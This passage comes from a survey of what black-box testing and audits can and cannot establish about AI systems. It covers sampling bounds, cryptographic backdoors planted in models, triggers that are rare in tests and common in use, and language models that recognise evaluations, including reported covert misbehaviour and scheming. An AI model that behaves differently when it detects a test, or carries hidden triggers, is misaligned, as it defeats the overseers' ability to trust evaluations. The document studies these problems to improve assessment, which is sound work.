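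Wu and colleagues also show that the formula cannot be improved much. Even with a radius of at most 1, some sets of environments require on the order of ln(m)/ε² tests. They prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable too, but only for protocols whose tests overlap sufficiently with every environment, and leave open whether this condition is necessary. Proving the result without it is difficult because a tiny set of items can make an environment's divergence from q huge while hardly affecting its failure rate.

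The method extends to infinitely many environments if each of them is close to one in a finite set. Suppose one item is a shift of k orders, each of which is an emergency with the same unknown probability. Whatever this probability is, the number of shifts the laboratory has to test grows only slightly faster than √k. For k = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the laboratory has to test about 42,000 shifts, again ignoring constants, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of emergencies and routine orders.

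### Why tests cannot rule out every failure

All these guarantees concern averages. A claim that a system gets every sum right, or that no prompt makes it misbehave, is a worst-case claim, and Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing can be nearly useless for such claims.

One theorem concerns systems that either fail or succeed on each n-bit input. The assessor wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, using at most T queries. If T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻², no protocol can do this for every system with probability at least 2/3. The result holds even if the assessor knows that the system is a small circuit, meaning a network of logic gates whose size is proportional to n.

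Take a program that adds two numbers below 1,048,576. Each number takes 20 bits, so n = 40 and there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. With M = 1,000, the theorem covers any assessor who makes up to 2³⁸/2,001 queries, which is about 137 million. The proof has six steps:

1. Consider a program that never fails, and a set of faulty programs that each fail on 2,001 consecutive inputs and nowhere else. One of them might be wrong only when the first number is 734,120 and the second is between 5,000 and 7,000.
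2. Toss a coin. On heads, give the assessor the perfect program. On tails, give the assessor a faulty program whose failures start at a random place.
3. Suppose first that the assessor uses no randomness. As long as every answer is correct, the assessor asks a fixed sequence of at most 137 million questions, because each choice can depend only on earlier results, and those are all successes.
4. A random block of 2,001 inputs contains at least one of these questions with probability at most about 137 million × 2,001 / 1.1 trillion, or 1/4. So with probability of about 3/4 or more, a faulty program produces exactly the same record as the perfect one.
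5. After a record with no failures, the assessor has to report some number. If it is 1,000 or less, it is off by more than 1,000 for the faulty program. If it is more than 1,000, it is off by more than 1,000 for the perfect program. In the first case the assessor is wrong with probability of about ½ × ¾ = 3/8 or more, and in the second with probability at least ½. Both exceed 1/3.
6. Randomness doesn't help, because a randomised protocol amounts to picking one of many fixed protocols by chance, and each of these errs at least about 3/8 of the time. Some program must therefore cause it to err that often.

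The restriction to small circuits makes no difference because the faults are simple. A faulty program only has to check whether its input lies between two stored values, and 40 bits are enough to specify where the failures start. The assessor can make millions of times more queries than there are bits in the fault's description and still miss the fault.

The theorem is consistent with the rule of three. By that rule, if 137 million random tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which still allows about 24,000 failing inputs.

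### Whether failures this rare matter

A program that fails on 2,001 out of 1.1 trillion inputs fails on about one in 550 million random sums. Someone who did 100 random sums a day would see an error about once every 15,000 years. A guarantee about the average is enough for a user whose inputs resemble random draws and for whom one error does little harm. The theorem gives that user no reason to distrust an average-case estimate.

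Passing a finite number of tests gives less assurance when a system has very many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A program that fails on about one in 500 million random inputs would fail about twice a day if it received a billion of them daily.

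People's inputs also aren't random, as in the earlier grocery bill case. An accountant who adds a fixed rent of 734,120 to monthly bills between 5,000 and 7,000 would get a wrong total every month. More generally, a trigger can be rare in tests and common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses this case, which a later section discusses. Anyone who planted the fault would also know exactly which inputs trigger it.

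The Pentium processor of the early 1990s had a real fault of this kind. Its division table was missing five entries, and *Byte* magazine estimated that about one random division in 9 billion gave an inaccurate result. An assessor would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an inaccurate result. Most users would probably never have encountered the error, but the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed it in 1994 while computing with prime numbers, and Intel took a charge of $475 million, largely to replace the processors. Chip makers responded by using formal verification much more, but this method requires the design, which a black-box assessor does not have.

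### What structure buys

The proof works because an assessor who sees the system succeed on one input learns nothing about untested inputs. An assessor who knows how the inputs are related can do better, but some knowledge helps only a little. For example, if the assessor knew that any failure would span 2,001 consecutive inputs, testing every 2,001st input would always detect it but would take about 549 million queries.

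Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example in which structure greatly reduces the number of tests needed. A parity function looks at a fixed set of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the correct function uses one set of bits and the system uses another. Pick a bit that belongs to only one of the two sets. Flipping it changes the output of exactly one function, so the functions agree on exactly one of the two inputs, before or after the flip. They therefore disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A system with the wrong set has about one chance in a million of passing 20 independent random tests, even if there are a trillion possible inputs.

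This guarantee holds only if the system is a parity function. A program that computes the right parity except on 2,001 inputs would almost certainly pass the same 20 tests. The assessor needs some other reason to believe that the system is a parity function, such as a design document or help from the provider, which a later section discusses.

### Machines with a known number of states

Engineers have studied a more practical kind of structure, the finite-state machine, since Edward Moore's work of 1956. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and each input makes it produce an output and possibly move to another state. The lock on the hospital robot's medicine drawer might be one, with a few buttons as inputs and states such as "locked", "waiting for the second digit" and "open".

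The assessor has a specification in the form of such a machine and wants to know whether a black-box device behaves the same way on every sequence of inputs. Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can establish this. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that a device could match the specification for the length of the longest test and deviate after that. The assessor therefore has to assume that the device belongs to a particular class of machines, called a fault domain. This class plays the same role as the class F in the (ε, δ) guarantee.

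The usual fault domain contains every machine with at most a given number of states. Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) independently showed how to construct a complete test suite for it, meaning that a device in the class passes every test only if it matches the specification. Their W-method allows the device e more states than the specification and builds each test from three parts:

1. a sequence of inputs that leads to one of the specification's states;
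2. any sequence of up to e + 1 further inputs;
3. a sequence from a set that tells the specification's states apart by their outputs.

The second part has to be this long because a fault in a device with e extra states could be up to e steps away from the states the assessor already knows how to reach, and one more input is needed to test what the device does there. The assessor resets the device before each test. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) emphasises that, if the device has no more states than the specification, passing a suite of polynomial size establishes equal outputs on infinitely many input sequences.

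The number of tests grows quickly with the extra states. For a specification with S states and I possible inputs, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives it as at most on the order of S² · Iᵉ⁺¹. If the drawer lock's specification has 10 states and 5 buttons, and one ignores constant factors, the numbers are:

| Extra states allowed | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
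| 1 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 12,500 |
| 5 | About 1.6 million |
| 10 | About 4.9 billion |

Moore's example of a combination lock shows why a better-designed test suite can't avoid this growth. Suppose the drawer follows its specification until someone enters a secret sequence of ten button presses, after which it opens for anyone. With 5 buttons there are about 9.8 million such sequences, and a complete suite must try all of them.

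Vaandrager and Melse point out that assessors usually have no sensible way to set a small limit on the number of extra states. Each additional yes-or-no variable in the software can double the number of states. One such variable could take the drawer lock from 10 states to 20, as in the last row of the table.

They propose assuming instead that every state of the device is within k inputs of a state that the assessor reaches by following the specification. This allows far more states, up to 256 for a specification with 10 states, 5 buttons and k = 2. They prove that several existing methods, including the W-method, already give complete suites for this larger class. About 12,500 tests would therefore find any fault within two button presses of normal operation, but could still miss the ten-button sequence. Three other well-known methods do not always give this guarantee, although they are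 complete for the older class.

These methods work much better for a drawer lock than for a language model. They assume that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and that the assessor has an exact specification. A language model may also have 100,000 possible tokens, or pieces of words, at each step, so allowing for one extra state would multiply the number of tests by 100,000.

### Searching for rare failures in language models

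Nobody has an exact description of how a language model's responses to different prompts are related, but assessors can look for regularities in its behaviour. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one output shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually look harmless in a single test, but assessors can still use that probability to learn about how likely other prompts might be to produce the behaviour.

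The forecasting method assumes that if the highest elicitation probability among the prompts is written as 10⁻ˣ, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies x by roughly the same factor. For example, if x is 6 for 100 prompts and 4 for 1,000, the factor is 2/3. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is then x = 4 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 1.8, which is a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, the method fits the pattern to the ten highest values.

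Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Claude from 2024, using prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The team mostly calculated elicitation probabilities from the model's output token probabilities, which an outside assessor may not be able to see. Estimating them by repeated sampling would take much more computation.

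An assessor can also search for failures instead of drawing prompts at random. Kaur treats a whole search by a skilled attacker as a single test. Suppose such a search would find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and in 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe system fails on one random prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, Kaur calculates that about 4,400 random prompts without a failure would provide as much evidence. To justify the 90% figure, the assessor has to try the search on systems known to be unsafe whose faults are about as hard to find as any in the system under test.

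Neither approach would help with the faulty adding program. It makes mistakes only within its block of 2,001 inputs, so its answers to nearby sums don't reveal the fault, and a search of 137 million queries finds the block at most about a quarter of the time.

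## How much access the assessor has

The fault in the last section's adding program can go undetected through 137 million queries, but an assessor that could read the code might find the fault in minutes, because the code has to compare each input with two stored values. How much an assessor can establish therefore depends on what the provider lets it see as well as how many tests it runs.

### From outputs to weights

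Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the assessor can use | What it could show about a model that does sums |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the assessor chooses | Whether the model answers 23 + 34 correctly |
| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as output probabilities or activations | How likely the model was to answer wrongly |
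| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, through an interface that prevents copying the weights | Which internal steps the answer depends on |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, on the assessor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the provider's own test results | Whether the training data contained the test questions |

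Access to output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an assessor needs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose it gets a particular sum wrong once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an error. If the model answers without reasoning first, an assessor who also sees the probabilities can calculate the chance of the right answer from a single query. This helps less with harmful advice, because a model can word it in countless ways, each with its own probability.

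Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes on the way from input to output. An assessor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from them. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can show only that the model did not pander in those conversations. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the activations. In practice, an assessor learns only that the probes it tried could not recover this information.

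An assessor with access to the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures systematically instead of by trial and error. It can also train the model further, which sometimes restores an ability that earlier training had suppressed.

Outside-the-box access is useful for deciding what to test, but it can't replace testing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that models with the same training data, training procedure or network design can still behave very differently. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weighting could have asked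 about this earlier, but would have needed the ranking system's outputs to find the answer.

### What records, queries and code can reveal

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) analyzes mathematically what an assessor gains from different kinds of access. It considers programs that predict probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can observe this chance, only whether the patient survived. To check the program, a medical board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or drawn at random using the program's predictions, and tries to tell which.

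Let p be the program, i a patient, o* the real outcome and õ an outcome drawn from the prediction. A test A looks at this information and returns 0 or 1. The program passes if, for every test A in a given class,

| Pr( A(i, o*; p) = 1 ) − Pr( A(i, õ; p) = 1 ) | ≤ ε.

The definition has four versions, which differ in what A can see of p:

- With no access, A sees only the patient's file and the outcome.
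- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
- With oracle access, it can ask for predictions about any other patient, including invented ones.
- With code access, it sees the whole program.

Suppose half of the patients have a 90% chance of survival and half have a 10% chance, but the program swaps the two predictions. If the board's tests cannot use the files to tell the groups apart, the board sees about half of the patients survive whether the outcomes are real or generated, so it does not detect the error. With sample access, it finds that most of the patients who were given a 90% chance died.

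Oracle access can reveal more, but only if the board chooses its questions based on the case it is examining. Dwork and colleagues prove this with a problem about networks. In a simplified version, a program counts how many groups of five people in a town all know one another. Checking the count directly is slow. But the board can ask the program how many such groups of four there are among each person's acquaintances, add up the answers, and divide by five. If it has already checked the program's answers about groups of four in a similar way, it can verify the count for groups of five quickly. The actual proof uses yes-or-no questions derived from such counts and corrects for occasional wrong answers.

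A board with only sample access is much easier to satisfy. However complicated reality is, some program only moderately larger than the board's tests will pass all of them, and its predictions may still be far from the true probabilities. With oracle access, there are cases where any program that passes must do far more computation than the tests themselves, provided that counting cliques in a graph (groups of nodes that are all connected to each other) is as hard as computer scientists believe. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a program, rather than only see its past predictions.

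A hospital robot's delivery log provides sample access, and a laboratory that can give the robot orders has oracle access, which is what most people mean by black-box access. The theorem concerns predictions rather than arbitrary tasks, and its hard case is artificial. But the robot's log may likewise contain no orders of the kind the laboratory most wants to see.

### Is black-box access enough?

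Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it tests the system that people will use. They add that, compared with deeper access, black-box testing reveals less about trade secrets and lets assessors use the same procedure on systems that work differently inside. Like some deeper forms of access, it also lets assessors test situations that have not yet arisen.

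Cen and Alur add that AI is better suited to such tests than people are, because recruiters who know they are being tested can hide their prejudices, whereas an AI system's answers in an audit are, in their view, guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong, since a provider can submit a different version and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. The next two sections discuss these cases, and Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulation to future work.

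Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. There are too many possible inputs to try, so assessors must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures. They also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also note that researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models. White-box access would therefore help an assessor even if users will only have black-box access.

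The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient. They propose using hypothesis tests to decide what else an assessor needs. The assessor writes the requirement as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system, presumes either that the system meets it or that it doesn't, and then works out what evidence would overturn that presumption.

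For example, suppose the robot may fail at most 10% of emergency deliveries, and it fails 3 out of 20. If the assessor presumes compliance, the robot passes the assessment, because a robot with a failure rate of exactly 10% would do at least this badly about a third of the time. If the assessor presumes non-compliance, the robot does not pass. Even 20 successful deliveries would be too few, because passing at a 5% significance level requires at least 29 deliveries without a failure. A provider therefore has a reason to allow as little testing as possible when the assessor presumes compliance, and to allow more when the assessor presumes non-compliance.

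The requirement also affects what kind of access is useful. Random queries are enough if g concerns an average over a known mix of orders. If g concerns the worst failure on any input, the assessor also needs other knowledge of the system, which may have to come from its weights or design documents.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much access to give by default and what the drawbacks are. Cen and Alur think that full access is often unnecessary and can expose a company to competitors or attackers, and that audits tailored to each system's internals would be hard to do at scale. Casper and colleagues think that more demanding audits need deeper access, and that providers can limit leaks through restricted interfaces, supervised sites and confidentiality agreements. The case for deeper access is strongest for rare failures and suppressed abilities, while many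 of Cen and Alur's examples concern averages, such as the rates at which hiring software selects different groups.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

Even full access does not guarantee that an assessor will find what a provider has hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

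Their first method uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the key. The company adds a check to the program that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature for it. If the signature is valid, the program gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. An assessor would have to forge a signature to find an application that triggers the hidden behaviour.

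The guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, no black-box test whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem can distinguish the altered program from the original. The last section's theorem, by contrast, limited the number of queries but not the computing power.

An assessor who read the program might notice the signature check but could not find an input that triggers it. The second method hides the change even from an assessor with the weights and the training data. It applies to certain small networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers. Telling the altered numbers from unaltered ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions)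 that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they leave open whether the hidden behaviour would survive in most neural networks, where training changes the initial random numbers.

How a trigger is installed also affects whether an assessor can learn it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, an assessor with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. A rule too hard for the assessor to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to install this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, both attacker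 and assessor succeeded as they got more examples, and when the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

This result is less reassuring when the provider is the attacker, because a provider can also tamper with the weights or the random numbers. The assessor also needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, which white-box access does not supply.

### Trading access for data and computing power

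Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure what access is worth compared with more queries or more computing power. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose a property to assess, such as the gap between a classifier's approval rates for two groups.
2. Choose a measure of the assessor's success, such as the average error of its estimates.
3. Design a probe that estimates the property from what the assessor can see, and train it on cases with known answers.
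4. Choose which resources to vary and in what amounts.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves connecting the combinations that score equally well.

The experiments start with outputs only, then add raw scores or word probabilities, then internal layers, beginning with the one closest to the output. They measure data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. If a curve connects a combination of deep access and few queries to one of shallow access and many queries, the assessor can use more data in place of deeper access.

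| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems assessed | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Gain from access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first visible layer |
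| Gain from data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Mostly up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from computing power | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Access to a system's internals adds little when measuring fairness gaps, because a gap is the difference between two groups' average outputs. Computing power seems valuable partly because of the method chosen. An assessor could subtract one group's approval rate from the other's, which takes almost no computing. The probe instead had to process thousands of numbers when it used 100 queries, and its smallest versions had only one neuron per layer.

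In the second experiment, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With outputs only, the probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one) was about 0.50, no better than guessing. The raw score added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer may help because it retains the most information about the input.

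The result depends on how the developer cheats. The researchers chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real ones. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly, because the model was unsure about such inputs.

The third experiment used transcripts of language models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the instructions. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. On average, thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, and for Mistral, one of the four models, it could do so fully. Each layer further from the output added at most 0.01 on average.

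These probes were much worse at detecting other kinds of lies. With all layers and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The AUROC was close to chance for Llama and Mistral when the models chose wrong answers to questions from users who stated harmful intentions. More training data often slightly worsened performance on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to the original kind. If a provider offers more transcripts instead of deeper access, the transcripts may therefore do little to help the assessor detect lies it has not anticipated.

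Goyal and colleagues point out that their scores are lower bounds on what an assessor could achieve with the same resources, because someone may find a better method. A high score suggests that the access was sufficient in that experiment, but a low score does not prove that it was insufficient. For example, their probe for manipulated answers evaluates one answer at a time. An assessor who sees only outputs might score above 0.50 by also querying many similar cases and looking for contradictions.

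## When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

A laboratory examines a robot during the assessment, however much access it gets, but the hospital cares about how the robot will behave on its wards next year. To apply the results, the hospital has to assume that the robot in use behaves like the robot tested. This assumption can fail if the inputs in use are different, the provider supplies a different robot, or the robot changes after the assessment.

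### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, by Vishal Srivastava (not the Siddharth Srivastava who works on taskable systems), analyses a system with a trigger. On most inputs its outputs are the same as a safe system's, but on inputs that meet the trigger condition it does worse. Let t be the share of test inputs that meet the condition, and u the share of inputs that do so in use. (The paper writes these as ε and δ, which have a different meaning there than in an (ε, δ) guarantee.)

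The trigger can be unintentional. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow. A customer in a snowy region would meet that condition on nearly every trip.

Let L be the difference in expected loss between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that do not. In use, the system's average loss is then higher than the safe system's by uL. For an assessor who draws m test inputs at random, the argument has four steps:

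1. Toss a coin, and give the assessor either the safe system or the one with the trigger.
2. With probability (1 − t)ᵐ, no test input meets the condition, and the record is the same for both systems.
3. The assessor then has to report one estimate for two possible truths that are uL apart. The estimate is off by at least uL/2 for one of the two systems, and half the time the coin has picked that system.
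4. The average error is therefore at least ½ × uL/2 × (1 − t)ᵐ, or (uL/4)(1 − t)ᵐ. For at least one of the systems, the expected error must be as large as this average.

Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 tests, and that one input in 10,000 meets the condition in tests but one in five does in use. The system always fails on these inputs and never on others, so L = 1. Then (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905, and the worst-case error across the two systems is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, however the laboratory analyses the results. Any estimate's errors for the two systems add up to at least 0.2, and counting both errors doubles the bound to about 0.09.

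The rule of three still holds in this example. After 1,000 successes, it puts the failure rate on test inputs below 0.3%, and the actual rate on those inputs is 0.01%. In use, however, the system fails 20% of the time. The assessor would need about 30,000 random test inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 20 inputs from actual use for a 99% chance.

The guaranteed error is much smaller for an assessor who can choose any input and base each choice on earlier results. The bound is (tL/4)(1 − mt), or about 0.00002 with the same figures. The proof has to hold for every way of choosing inputs, so it uses a trigger scattered at random over all possible inputs. Any new input then meets the condition with probability t, whatever the assessor has learned. But a scattered trigger is just as rare in use, so the system fails on average on one real input in 10,000, and an assessor who reports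 that it never fails is off by only 0.0001. A condition that is common in use has to cover many of the inputs that users send. An assessor who can guess what those inputs look like can try them, for example by driving the car in snow.

Cryptography can prevent such guesses. The paper assumes a one-way function with a trapdoor, a secret that makes the function easy to reverse. Each input has two parts and meets the trigger condition if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random inputs almost never meet this condition. But someone who knows the secret and controls the inputs in use, perhaps through the provider's own app, can attach the right second part to every request. The trigger rate is then practically 0 in tests and 1 in use, and no efficient black-box test can distinguish the system from a safe one.

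This result requires that the assessor cannot compute the function. Otherwise it could pick any second part, compute the matching first part and set off the trigger. The signature scheme of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this weakness because someone who can check a signature still cannot forge one. The assessor must also never obtain a request from actual use, because it could replay that request. The paper states that its bounds are for worst-case systems and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

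The paper also considers an assessor who uses a probe to read from the system's internals whether an input meets the condition. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both for inputs that meet the condition and for those that don't, the paper's theorem requires about 62,000 inputs from actual use to estimate the loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An assessor who had inputs from use could instead run the system on them and score the results, and by Hoeffding's inequality 738 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy and confidence.

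### Models that recognise tests

For a language model, the trigger condition could be that a request does not look like a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much a model's behaviour depends on whether the context looks like a test. The assessor gives the model the same tasks in test-like contexts and in contexts that resemble ordinary use, and scores some behaviour in both. The evaluation differential is the average score in the test-like contexts minus the average in the others.

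An overall average cannot reveal this difference. Suppose one model behaves well in every test-like context and badly in all others, while a second behaves well half the time in both kinds of context. Over an equal mix of the two kinds, both models behave well half the time, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

Vishwarupe and colleagues show how this can overturn a safety claim. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and someone concludes that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the conclusion is false. A claim that the model can do something is more robust, because success in a test still shows that the model can do it under those conditions.

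Recent models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from ordinary use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best, so models released since then may do better.

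These scores depend on how they were measured. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, and every model that rated the transcripts rated those by Claude models as most like real use. Li and colleagues also found that questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. They had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. Assessors usually look for unprompted recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results showing that this method can be misleading. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the rate at which the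 model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

Other evidence suggests models recognise more tests than they mention. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of test recognition in its model Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few explicit remarks about being tested, but describes that result as a lower bound.

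Interpretability methods, which analyse a model's internal activity, do not yet solve this problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. When its instructions identified it as a model with this habit, the sign appeared in nearly all its answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test, 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests and 15% of its answers to real users. The researchers tried three kinds of interpretability method, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

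A model that recognises a test gives misleading results only if it acts on that recognition, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers. Assessors and providers still take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

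If a model recognises only some tests, this is more likely to distort its average result than to hide its failures completely. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 26% of tests, an assessor who runs 1,000 tests will see about 74 cases of misbehaviour. If it recognises 99%, the assessor will see about one, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Misbehaviour would be harder to detect if it occurred only when the model was almost certain that a request was real. In the trigger model, this lowers t, but it also lowers u, because many real requests are ambiguous.

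An assessor can estimate the differential directly by running matched tasks in both kinds of context, provided the judge scores them the same way. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks exist only as tests, such as scenarios that testers invent to provoke misconduct, so there is no behaviour in ordinary use to compare.

### Checking which model an interface serves

Many companies run language models that others developed and sell access to them through an API. To save money, they may compress the model or replace it with a cheaper one, so an assessment of the original model may not apply to the one customers use.

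Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The assessor has a reference copy of the model, or answers from the same interface at an earlier date, and tests whether the answers come from the same distribution:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, and collect about ten answers to each from the reference copy and from the interface.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same character.
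3. Add the average agreement among the reference answers to the average agreement among the interface's answers, then subtract twice the average agreement between the two groups.
4. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recompute the result. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, conclude that the distributions differ.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each a single character. The reference copy gives them equally often, but the interface gives one 90% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.50, two interface answers with probability 0.82, and a reference answer and an interface answer with probability 0.50. The expected result is 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. It would be 0 if the two distributions were the same.

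In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that each serve one model from one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. A model that differs is not necessarily worse, since the size of the difference was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on programming problems.

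A provider that sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model is harder to catch than one that sends every request there. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognised them could send them all to the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that tests based only on output text withstand some forms of evasion but not others. Output probabilities allow stronger tests, but not every provider reveals them.

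Honest providers also differ, for example in how much randomness they allow, so an assessor can mistake an unusual setting for a substitute model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for this. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, then adjusts the assumed temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the batch is about as surprising as expected. This corrects for an unusual setting, which affects the whole batch, but individual answers from a substitute model remain surprising. If too many are still more than three standard deviations above the expected value, the test flags the endpoint. The threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

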